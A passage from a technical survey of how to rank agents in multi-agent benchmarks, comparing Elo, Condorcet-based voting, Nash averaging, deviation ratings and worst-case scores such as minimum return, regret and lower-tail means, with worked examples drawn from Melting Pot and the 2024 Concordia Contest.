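Elo raises the winner's rating after each match and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was a surprise. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo therefore ranks agents by total wins if they all meet equally often. When applied to complete rankings from each scenario, it gives the same order as rank points.

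Elo can rank an agent first even though it loses to a rival head to head. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five votes. Two rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both A and B by three to two. But A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C only 6, so Elo puts A first. A leads because it beats B in all five votes, and without B, Elo would put C first.

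Adding copies of an agent makes Elo's predictions less accurate. In an example from the 2023 paper, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Soft Condorcet Optimization also gives each agent a rating, $\theta$, but chooses the ratings to minimise

$$\sum_{a \neq b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

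where $N(a,b)$ is the number of votes that rank $a$ above $b$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the cost changes. A comparison costs almost nothing if the ratings clearly agree with it and almost 1 if they clearly disagree, so the sum approximates the number of disagreements. In the five-vote example, the order C, A, B disagrees with four of the individual comparisons and A, C, B with five. The method therefore puts C first.

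Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating at the minimum of this sum. The usual search procedure may not find the minimum, but in their tests on real voting data it put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in each size group up to 500 candidates. In practice, the method helps most when data are incomplete. In simulated tournaments, it recovered the true order best when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. It is less necessary in a contest like Melting Pot, because every entry plays every scenario and an exact voting rule is easy to compute.

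### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, keeps the size of the scores but chooses the weights automatically. It imagines a game between two players. One chooses a mix of agents, $p$, to make the expected score as high as possible. The other chooses a mix of tasks, $q$, to make it as low as possible:

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\;\sum_{i,t} p_i\, S_{it}\, q_t$$

Here $S_{it}$ is agent $i$'s score on task $t$. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own mix. An agent's Nash average is its mean score weighted by the equilibrium mix of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weights most evenly.

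With S, G and H, the task player avoids B and C, because G scores 1.0 there and only 0.9 in A and D. Any mix of A and D holds G to 0.9, but S's score rises with the weight on A and passes G's once that weight exceeds 0.7/2.4 ≈ 0.29. The most even mix within that limit puts 0.29 on A and 0.71 on D, which gives S and G 0.90 each and H 0.60. H wins under the median and rank points but comes last here because D, its one weak substrate, has most of the weight.

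The method is meant to make copies of a task harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Mean of three tasks | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Adding the near-copy moves A from first to last and C from last to first. Nash averaging puts 0.70 of the weight on task 1 and 0.30 on task 3, with or without the near-copy. A and C tie at 85.06 and B scores 85.00, so the method barely separates the three agents.

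Adding an exact copy of a task gives the task player no new way to lower the score. The player can only divide the original task's weight between the copies, which leaves every agent's weighted mean unchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the weight is divided this way.

That settles the matter if there is only one equilibrium. In the example with S, G and H there are many, since any weight on A from 0 to 0.29 will do, and the maximum-entropy rule may pick a different one after someone adds copies:

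| Agent | Original Nash average | One extra copy of D | Two extra copies of D | G scores 0.91 instead of 0.90 in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

If two extra copies of D are added, the most even mix gives a quarter of the weight to A and to each of the three Ds, and S no longer ties for first. Exact ties like G's two scores of 0.9 are rare in real data, so this exception should seldom matter.

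A more serious problem is that the equilibrium can jump after a small change in the data, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. The last column of the table shows an example. If G scores 0.91 in A, the task player puts all the weight on D, and S drops from a tie for first to last. With noisy scores, a designer would have to recompute the ranking on many resampled sets of episodes to see whether it is stable.

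They also warn that the method is adversarial and that its weights are only as good as the data. Suppose a bug in a fifth substrate holds S to 0.10, G to 0.05 and H to 0.12. The task player would put all the weight on that substrate, and H would win by 0.02. Results also depend on how the scores are scaled. When Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to the Atari data, they had to rescale the scores because one game with large negative scores would otherwise have taken all the weight. Even after rescaling, the method used only 4 of the 54 games and returned a four-way tie. When they added a human and a random player, it again used four games, but only one was from the original four.

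Lanctot and colleagues also object to the aim itself, because if copies of a task never matter, a designer can't give an important task more weight by repeating it. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

This objection is convincing for a fixed list of scenarios, because the designer can remove exact duplicates before release. Automatic protection is more useful when outsiders can add tasks. On a public leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts, for example, someone could flood the test with prompts that suit one model.

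### Deviation ratings for games with mixed motives

Nash averaging assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. In most Melting Pot substrates, all the players can gain or lose together, for example from a clean river or a dead orchard. Such games can have several equilibria that give different ratings, with no obvious way to choose between them. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first rating that is unaffected by copies in games with any number of players and any mix of motives.

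They use coarse correlated equilibria. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of strategies in which no player can gain, on average, by committing to one fixed strategy while the others continue as before. For player $p$, the gain from switching to strategy $a'_p$ is

$$\delta_p(a'_p) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a'_p, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big]$$

where $G_p$ is the player's payoff, $a$ a combination of everyone's strategies and $a_{-p}$ the strategies of the other players. The method chooses $\sigma$ to make the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the gains that can't go any lower, and repeats the process with the rest. A strategy's rating is its final gain. The highest possible rating is 0, and a negative rating is what a player would lose on average by switching to that strategy.

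Because the method selects the gains directly, it doesn't have to choose between equilibria that produce the same gains. Copying a strategy doesn't change the range of possible gains, so the ratings stay the same.

Marris and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant. The example with S, G and H is again an exception because it has many equilibria. Deviation ratings use the equilibrium that puts all the weight on D, so G is rated 0, H −0.5 and S −0.7. Extra copies of D no longer affect the ratings, but a small change in a score can still cause a large change in them. If G's score in A fell from 0.90 to 0.89, S's rating would rise from −0.7 to 0, tying with G.

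Marris and colleagues also rated language models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks. In their game, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task that separates them. Four models tied for first, each strong on different tasks. The tie is informative, but a contest with one prize would need another rule to break it.

The amount of computation needed is a bigger obstacle for multi-agent benchmarks. With 25 agents and four interchangeable seats, there are 20,475 possible groups, which would take about 1.6 million episodes at 80 per group. If the payoffs are the agents' own returns, agents also get no credit for leaving the other players better off.

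### What happened in the Concordia Contest

The 2024 Concordia Contest shows how much these choices can matter. Teams wrote code that controlled how a language model agent remembered events, reasoned and chose what to do. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams with larger budgets couldn't use a better one. Another program, the Game Master, described the world in text and decided the effects of each action.

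Two of the five substrates are the haggling and strike games mentioned earlier. In a third, contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and talk between rounds. In a fourth, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same pub. In the last, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

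The organisers first rated these agents by Elo on held-out scenarios. The top five then played with one another and with a baseline called the rational agent in a cross-play round. Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents by several voting rules. One rule, evaluation without aggregation, treats each run as a separate election instead of averaging the runs first.

| Agent | Elo, evaluation phase | Iterative maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Without aggregation | Elo, cross-play |
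|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 4th | 2nd= | 8th | 13th | 1561 (1st) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 5th | 4th | 3rd | 1st | 1538 (2nd) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 6th | 5th | 5th | 4th= | 1533 (3rd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 2nd | 6th | 1st= | 4th= | 1476 (4th) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 15th= | 14th= | 14th | 16th= | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1st | 1st | 1st= | 2nd= | 1433 (6th) |

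MegaMind led the evaluation phase but came last in cross-play, below the baseline. The eventual winner, cgcal, had ranked from joint 2nd to 13th in the evaluation phase, depending on the ranking rule.

Smith and colleagues describe the top of the ranking as more stable than it is in their results. They say that the same three agents were strongest under every method, but only MegaMind is in the top three in all five evaluation-phase rankings. They also say that cgcal was never in the top five, but it is there in three of the rankings.

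The ranked-pairs column needs particular caution. MegaMind's Copeland score was 25 out of 25, so it beat every other agent head to head. On the same votes, ranked pairs would have to put it alone in first place, but the table shows it tied. The scores in that table also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as Copeland scores must. They may therefore be Copeland scores from a different version of the data, in which case cgcal's 8th place is little evidence of how it ranks under ranked pairs.

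In the evaluation phase, MegaMind led cgcal by only 24 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53%, and the tables give no margins of error. In cross-play, cgcal led by 128 points, or an expected win rate of 68%. Chance may explain part of the reversal, but the co-players also changed, from agents the organisers had built to the other finalists. MegaMind chose from a set of personalities to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground but still pursued its own profit. MegaMind's approach may have worked better against the organisers' co-players than against other strong agents, though one contest can't establish that.

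A better aggregate would not have prevented the upset, because MegaMind was a Condorcet winner in the evaluation phase and any Condorcet-consistent rule would have ranked it first. The organisers had to run it with other entrants to see how it would do with them.

The choice of rule affected how bad MegaMind's fall looked. All three voting rules that Smith and colleagues applied to the cross-play results put it fourth, ahead of Super agent and the baseline. Voting rules can rank an agent higher than Elo does if it narrowly beats some rivals and loses heavily to others. Suppose MegaMind won 55% of its matches against both Super agent and the baseline, but only 10% against each of the other three finalists. Its average win rate would be 28%. If the baseline won 45% against both MegaMind and Super agent and 30% against each of the top three, it would average 36%. Elo would then rank the baseline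 above MegaMind, even though MegaMind won most of their matches against each other.

Cgcal won the cross-play round under Elo and all three voting rules, so its victory did not depend on how the organisers combined those results. But it would not have reached the final if they had picked the five finalists from the table labelled ranked pairs, or by evaluation without aggregation. Under Elo, the last finalist qualified by four points. A final with eight entrants would have included every agent that made the top five under any of the rules. When the qualifying margin is this small, a designer would do better to enlarge the final than to look for the perfect rule.

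Later events still use ratings. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ranks language models in a multiplayer game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion using a Plackett–Luce model. The model predicts finishing order from a single strength for each player, so like Elo it can't represent a cycle. *The GLEE Competition*, run by the IAB Workshop in August 2026, also ranked entrants by rating in games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. It placed each account by its best agent, which favours entrants who submit many variants and get lucky with one.

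## Scoring by the worst case

A worst-case score depends only on the scenario where the agent does worst. Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, it doesn't let an agent make up for failing with one kind of partner by doing well with another. Among the earlier agents S, G and H, the generalist G would win, with a lowest score of 0.9.

### Worst-case utility and worst-case regret

There are two ways to define the worst case. Villin and colleagues write $U(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected focal per-capita return of agent $\pi$ in scenario $\sigma$. The agent's *worst-case utility* over a set of scenarios $\Sigma$ is its lowest return:

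$$U_{\min}(\pi,\Sigma) = \min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} U(\pi,\sigma)$$

*Regret* is the gap between the best return that any agent could get in a scenario, $U^*(\sigma)$, and the return this agent gets. *Worst-case regret* is the largest such gap:

$$R_{\max}(\pi,\Sigma) = \max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\big[U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

The two measures can disagree, as they do for these invented agents:

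| Partners | Best possible return | K's return | L's return | K's regret | L's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 100 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Free riders | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

K has the higher worst-case utility (30 against 15), but L has the lower worst-case regret (25 against 50), because K gets only half of the utility achievable with the altruists.

Worst-case utility is the better choice when any return below a certain level does harm, whatever the cause. Regret is more useful when some partners make high returns impossible and the designer wants to know how far an agent fell short of the best return it could have achieved with them.

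Raw regret gives more influence to scenarios with high returns. As a share of the best possible return, K's lowest score is 50% and L's is 37.5%, so K again ranks higher. If scores are normalised so that the best response gets 1 in every scenario and a fixed low reference gets 0, an agent's worst regret is 1 minus its lowest score, and ranking by either measure gives the same order. A designer who has already normalised this way therefore doesn't need to calculate worst-case regret separately.

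Maximising return and minimising regret can differ in the worst case, but they are the same for averages over fixed teammates with fixed weights. *ROTATE* (2025), which introduces a training method for agents that have to work with unfamiliar teammates, shows this equivalence.

### Why the minimum holds for any mix of partners

A weighted mean can't be lower than the lowest score in it, and it equals that score when all the weight is on the worst scenario. If $\beta$ is a set of weights that add up to 1, then

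$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma) = U_{\min}(\pi,\Sigma)$$

An agent with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 averages at least 0.4 under any weights. A developer who doesn't know which partners the agent will meet can rely on that figure, as long as the partners all come from the tested set. Nash averaging also chooses weights through a game, but it applies the same weights to all agents, whereas worst-case scoring gives each agent the weights that are worst for it.

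The same idea can guide training. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues trained agents against the worst-case weights over possible environments and found them more robust than agents trained on uniform weights. Villin and colleagues apply this approach to partners instead of environments.

### Unwinnable scenarios and the price of regret

Suppose the designer adds a third scenario for K and L, in which the river is so polluted that no apples grow whatever the focal players do. Every agent, including K and L, gets a return of 0 in it, so every agent's worst-case utility is now 0. Their regret in this scenario is also 0, and worst-case regret is the largest regret in any scenario, so the new scenario doesn't change it.

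*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) studies agents that play in XLand, a vast collection of generated 3D games. It rejects the plain minimum as a score because the minimum can't show progress if even one task is impossible or extremely hard. In worst-case training, the weights on scenarios may also shift entirely to an unwinnable one, where the agent has nothing to learn.

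Minimising worst-case regret also has an advantage over averaging. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that if the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret also succeeds wherever success is possible. In an example similar to the paper's, a cautious policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Five risky policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different one. The risky policies average 80 in every environment, so however the environments are weighted, at least one risky policy has a higher mean than the cautious policy. But the cautious policy's worst regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100. Scoring by the minimum would also favour the cautious policy, unless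 a sixth, unwinnable environment gave every policy a minimum of 0.

Like best-response normalisation, regret requires a best response for every scenario, and training them takes a lot of compute. In their cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues trained each best response for 10 million steps. Ten training partners plus self-play made 11 scenarios, so the best responses took 110 million steps per kitchen. The agents they wanted to evaluate had only 40 million steps each.

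*JaxAHT* found that trained best responses are often too weak, so regret measured against them is too small. Because this error is likely to be largest with difficult partners, worst-case regret can miss the scenario where true regret is highest.

Regret can also be unavoidable. For example, a partner might cooperate only after a secret sequence of moves. The best response uses that sequence and earns a high return, while any agent meeting the partner for the first time earns almost nothing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes more generally that regret can stay high even where an agent is doing as well as its limited information allows. Once an agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, improving elsewhere doesn't change its score. *ROTATE* avoids some unrealistic cases by considering only competent teammates. A benchmark designer can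 similarly leave out partners that no unfamiliar agent could work with, and can use the mean to break ties.

### What worst-case training did in the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training partners. Their own method repeatedly gives more weight to the scenarios where the agent currently has the lowest return (*maximin utility*) or the highest regret (*minimax regret*), then trains the agent on the new mix. For comparison, they trained some agents on a uniform mix of the same partners and others only with copies of themselves.

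The first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 4 points each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The nine training partners included a pure cooperator, a pure defector, a random player and two versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Each agent also played with a copy of itself. The new partners were 512 policies that behaved similarly to the training partners.

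| Method | Average | Lowest return | Worst regret | Average, new partners | Lowest return, new partners | Worst regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
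| Random policy | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each of the first three methods did best on the measure it optimised. Self-play did worse than random play on every measure.

The highest possible score against a pure defector is 3 points, which the maximin agent gets by defecting in all three rounds. The uniform-mix agent roughly cooperates until its partner defects, so against the defector it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. The maximin agent's regret of 9 comes from playing with a copy of itself. Both defect and get 3 points each, but they would get 12 each if they cooperated.

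The maximin agent does badly with partners that would return cooperation because it saw almost no cooperation in training. The weights moved to the pure defector, so the agent learned to keep defecting while its opponent defects, but learned almost nothing about how to respond to a cooperative move. An agent that always defected would average 7.6 over the ten training scenarios, very close to the maximin agent's 7.69. This always-defecting agent would earn the full 15 points against a pure cooperator, but only 7 against a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating, where cooperating twice and then defecting would earn 13.

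A better policy with the same minimum exists, as Villin and colleagues suspected. Suppose an agent defects in the first round and keeps defecting if its opponent also defected. If the opponent cooperated, the agent cooperates in the second round and defects in the third. It still gets 3 from a pure defector, but gets 10 from the same tit-for-tat player. This agent and one that always defects have the same minimum, so a second measure is needed to tell them apart.

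The maximin agent's lowest return stayed at exactly 3.00 with the new partners because its worst scenario in both sets was self-play, in which it plays with a copy of itself rather than with any of the partners. The unchanged score is therefore not evidence that it copes well with the new partners. Reporting self-play separately would avoid this confusion.

### The cooking results

The second experiment used two kitchens from Melting Pot's Collaborative Cooking, where both players get 20 points for each soup. Villin and colleagues tested their agents on Melting Pot's own scenarios and compared them with published results for older algorithms, including V-MPO and OPRE:

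| Agent | Average | Lowest return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Uniform mix | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
| OPRE (published) | 102.3 | 14.6 | 292.7 |
| V-MPO (published) | 78.6 | 36.1 | 306.7 |
| Random policy | 60.6 | 0.0 | 307.3 |

The maximin agent's lowest return is equivalent to about 11 soups per episode, compared with 5 for the agent trained on a uniform mix. The comparison is fair because both agents were trained with the same partners, learning algorithm and number of steps.

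The worst-case objective itself may not explain the gap. The uniform-mix agent was trained to maximise its average over its training partners, but that average was also lower, at 209.7 against 266.9 for the maximin agent, so it evidently hadn't found the best policy within 40 million steps. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting weights worked like a curriculum and helped the maximin agent learn faster. With much longer training, the uniform-mix agent might catch up on the average, though not necessarily on the minimum.

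Minimax regret came second even on worst-case regret, possibly because the estimated best responses were too rough to guide training well.

The comparison with the published algorithms is much weaker. The agents trained with those algorithms had a billion training steps, 25 times as many, but no access to the ten training partners. Villin and colleagues also trained their agents on the average reward of the focal players and gave them a small bonus for putting tomatoes in the pot. The large differences in the table therefore can't be attributed to worst-case training alone.

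The results for OPRE and V-MPO come from the same earlier study, so they are easier to compare with each other. OPRE has the higher average but the lower minimum, so their ranking depends on the measure. Neither does well in its worst case, since OPRE's 14.6 points is less than one soup per episode and V-MPO's 36.1 is less than two. The published figures have no margins of error, so the order of the two is uncertain.

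All these scores combine the two kitchens. If Villin and colleagues averaged the minimum returns from the two kitchens, the lowest return in the worse kitchen is below the figure in the table.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A high minimum holds for any mix of the tested partners, but new partners may be worse than all of them. Villin and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over only if each new scenario is close to a tested one with the same number of focal players. They measure the distance by adding up the differences in the background players' action probabilities, in the situation where these differ most. If every new scenario is within $\epsilon$ of a tested one, then for any agent $\pi$ and new scenario $\sigma$ there is a tested scenario $\sigma'$ with

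$$|U(\pi,\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma')| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\, T^2 \rho_{\max}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. The agent's minimum over the new scenarios can therefore fall below its tested minimum by no more than this amount. For regret, the limit is twice as large.

In practice, the bound is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, $\epsilon$ was 0.5, $T$ was 3 and the largest reward was 5, so the bound allowed returns to differ by up to 11.25 in a game where they only range from 0 to 15. In a 1,000-step game with a maximum reward of 20 per step, guaranteeing a return to within 20 points would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.000002. The bound is still useful for showing that a worst-case guarantee is only as good as the coverage of the test set.

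The cooking experiment shows how much the minimum can change when the partners change. Villin and colleagues made a second set of ten partners in the same way as the training partners, changing only the random seed. The maximin agent's average fell by about a quarter, from 266.9 to 195.7, but its lowest return fell by 71%, from 225.3 to 66.0. It still had the highest minimum of all the methods, narrowly ahead of minimax regret, at 65.1.

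### Why an observed minimum is too low

The argument so far applies when the designer knows each scenario's expected return. In practice, the designer has to estimate these returns from a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually below the true expected return for its scenario.

Suppose an agent has a true normalised score of 0.8 in all 51 scenarios, and its score has a standard deviation of 0.9 between episodes. With 80 episodes per scenario, the mean score in each has a standard error of 0.9/√80 ≈ 0.10. The lowest of 51 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.26 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is 0.8 − 2.26 × 0.10 ≈ 0.57. With 4 episodes per scenario, the standard error is 0.45 and the expected minimum is about −0.2, which is below the worst baseline.

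| Number of scenarios | 4 episodes each | 20 episodes each | 80 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 22 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 51 | −0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The three rounds of the 2023 contest used 22 scenarios with 4 episodes each, 12 with 20, and 51 with 80. If this agent had been scored by its minimum, its score would have risen from −0.06 to 0.47 and then 0.57, even though the agent had not changed.

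The minimum score tends to fall as scenarios are added, because a new scenario can lower the minimum but never raise it. The new scenario may be harder than the rest. Even if it isn't, noise may make its score the lowest by chance. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) describes the equivalent effect for maximums, in which the highest of several noisy estimates rises as more options are added. Designers therefore shouldn't compare minimums from benchmarks with different numbers of scenarios.

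The bias also affects some agents more than others. If a second agent had the same true score of 0.8 everywhere but a standard deviation of only 0.3 between episodes, its expected minimum at 80 episodes would be 0.72. It would usually beat the first agent because it is more consistent, not because it copes with more partners. The minimum is also noisier than the mean. For the first agent, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations would be about 0.05 for the minimum and 0.014 for the mean over all scenarios.

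This matters little when one scenario is far worse than the others. If an agent's true score were 0.1 in one scenario and 0.8 in the rest, the observed minimum would average about 0.1. The minimum is therefore useful for finding large failures but poor for ranking agents that have none.

One remedy is to split the episodes in half, find the worst scenario on the first half and score it on the second. If all the true scores are equal, the result is correct on average, because bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over. Otherwise it tends to be too high, because the scenario chosen on the first half may not be the true worst. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves the equivalent results for a maximum and shows that splitting can produce a larger error than not splitting.

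Selecting the worst scenario with half the episodes and scoring it with the other half can give a less accurate estimate than the ordinary minimum. Suppose one of the 51 scenarios has a true score of 0.6 and the others 0.8. With 80 episodes, the ordinary minimum averages 0.54, which is 0.06 too low. With 40 episodes in each half, the scenario with the lowest score in the first half is the right one only about 22% of the time, so the split estimate averages 0.76, which is 0.16 too high. No method is free of bias in every case, but a designer could report both estimates, since the ordinary minimum is too low on average and the split estimate too high.

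### Lower-tail means

A more stable alternative is the *lower-tail mean*, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR. The designer sorts an agent's scenario scores from lowest to highest and averages the first $k$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{(j)}$$

Averaging a fixed fraction of the scenarios, taken from the worst, largely removes the effect of how many scenarios there are. For the agent with a true score of 0.8 everywhere, the mean of the worst ten of 51 scenarios would be about 0.66 at 80 episodes, compared with 0.57 for the minimum. With 500 scenarios, the mean of the worst 100 would still be about 0.66, while the expected minimum would drop to 0.49.

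The lower-tail mean and the minimum are both the lowest weighted average score an adversary could produce by reweighting the test scenarios. For the lower-tail mean, the adversary can change the weights only within limits, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If the scenarios start with equal weights and the mean covers the worst fifth, no scenario can receive more than five times its original weight. The lower-tail mean therefore protects against a mix of partners moderately different from the test set, while the minimum also protects against meeting a single kind of partner every time.

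CVaR notation can cause mistakes because papers use the subscript differently. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses a subscript of 0.9 for the mean over the hardest 10% of tasks, while *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses a subscript of 0.1 for the worst 10% of episodes. Describing the score in words, such as "mean of the worst ten scenarios", is safer.

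A designer has to average the episodes within each scenario before sorting the scenarios. If a designer instead put all 4,080 episodes in one list and averaged the worst fifth, the agent with a true score of 0.8 in every scenario would get about −0.46. That figure reflects how much the agent's episodes vary and doesn't show which partners it struggles with. Sorting episodes is useful when a single bad episode does serious harm. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a policy has a mean cost of 10 over 100 episodes but a mean cost of 100 over the worst ten.

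The same work warns that a tail measure needs to be paired with a measure of performance, because an agent can avoid penalties by no longer doing the task. For instance, if Melting Pot scored agents only on the harm they did to background players, an agent that stood still in Territory would get a perfect score.

A designer can also run more episodes in the scenarios where they would most improve the estimate of the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a small pilot to choose where to sample further. A simple version for a contest would run 20 episodes in each of the 51 scenarios, pick the ten with the worst pilot scores, and divide the remaining 3,060 episodes among them. Each would get 306 fresh episodes, for a standard error of about 0.05 instead of 0.10. As with splitting, the fresh episodes remove the effect of bad luck in the pilot, but the pilot may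 have missed a scenario that belongs in the tail.

Some benchmarks use a percentile instead. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) ranks agents by their 20th-percentile score over 1,000 test tasks. If that score is 0.5, the agent gets at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. The percentile is easy to explain, but it ignores how badly the agent does on the other 20%. An agent that scores 0.4 on those tasks gets the same result as one that scores −2.

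The 2021 XLand paper reports every percentile of an agent's scores from the lowest to the median, rather than a single percentile. It ranks one agent above another only if the first is at least as good at all of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more. This prevents an agent from winning through excellent results in less than half of the games. However, the rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked, which is a problem for a contest with one prize.

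### Pass marks

Requiring a pass mark in every substrate limits specialists without making the whole ranking depend on one result. Atari research informally used the human benchmark as a pass mark for each game. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier agents that scored more than ten times the human benchmark in some games but often learned nothing in others. Two leading agents, MuZero and R2D2, passed the benchmark in 51 and 52 of 57 games, and Agent57 was the first to pass it in all 57.

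For a contest, the designer could rank entries by the number of substrates in which they reach the pass mark, then by mean score. An entry that fails in one substrate would rank below every entry that passes in all of them, however high its mean. Among entries that pass in all substrates, an improvement in any substrate would still count, whereas ranking by the minimum score would count only improvements in an entry's worst substrate.

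The pass mark should apply to whole games rather than single scenarios. Suppose the mark is 0.5 and an agent has a true score of 0.6 in every scenario, with the same spread between episodes as before. With 80 episodes per scenario, it has about a 16% chance of missing the mark in any one scenario, so it would almost never pass all 51. In a game with 12 scenarios, the standard error of the game's mean is only 0.03, so the agent would nearly always pass. The drawback is that a good result with one kind of partner can still hide a failure with another in the same game.

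A 2026 benchmark for language models shows that a pass mark and a tail measure can favour different agents. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, had eight models collect records from a deliberately unreliable data service, with 50 runs per model. Two of them had nearly the same mean:

| Model | Mean | Lowest run | Mean of worst fifth of runs | Runs that reached 0.9 |
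|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60% |

GPT-5 reached the high pass mark more often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never failed badly. GPT-4o had a mean score of 0.805 but scored 0 in some runs. To check whether this was chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated one of its tasks 30 times. It succeeded in all 14 runs in which it changed an incorrect page number and failed in all 16 in which it didn't, so its lowest score reflected a real weakness. However, the benchmark measures the worst case over runs of a task, not over partners.

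Multi-agent benchmarks from the same year still use means. *JaxAHT* compares algorithms by their mean normalised return over teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) averages a model's scores on eight aspects of teamwork. Both could add a minimum or a lower-tail mean from existing runs, but the teamwork benchmark runs each test only three times, so its minimum would be very noisy.

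### Removing unwinnable scenarios

Before using any worst-case score, the designer should remove scenarios in which the agent's behaviour does not affect the return. Villin and colleagues require that at least two policies get different returns in every scenario. A designer can check this by running the baselines, the crude test agents and a best response, and looking for scenarios where they all get the same return within the margin of error.

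A scenario can distort the minimum even when agents score differently on it. If the best possible score is 0.1 and the worst is 0, no agent's minimum across scenarios can exceed 0.1. In this case, it is better to normalise by the best response or use regret than to drop the scenario.

Zhang and colleagues dropped a task because its required answer was too long for the models to submit, which capped scores at 0.46. This is a good reason to drop a task because the limit follows from the rules and applies to every model. Poor results from every existing agent are not a good enough reason. For example, the exploiter failed in Clean Up with three free riders, but agents trained on shared rewards could do better.

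The teamwork benchmark tests each model only on tasks it can solve alone. This helps to separate teamwork from general ability, but it also means that different models are tested on different tasks. If each model is scored by its worst result, a weak model could score higher than a stronger one because the hardest tasks were removed from its test. A contest should use the same tasks for every entry.

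### When the mix of partners is known

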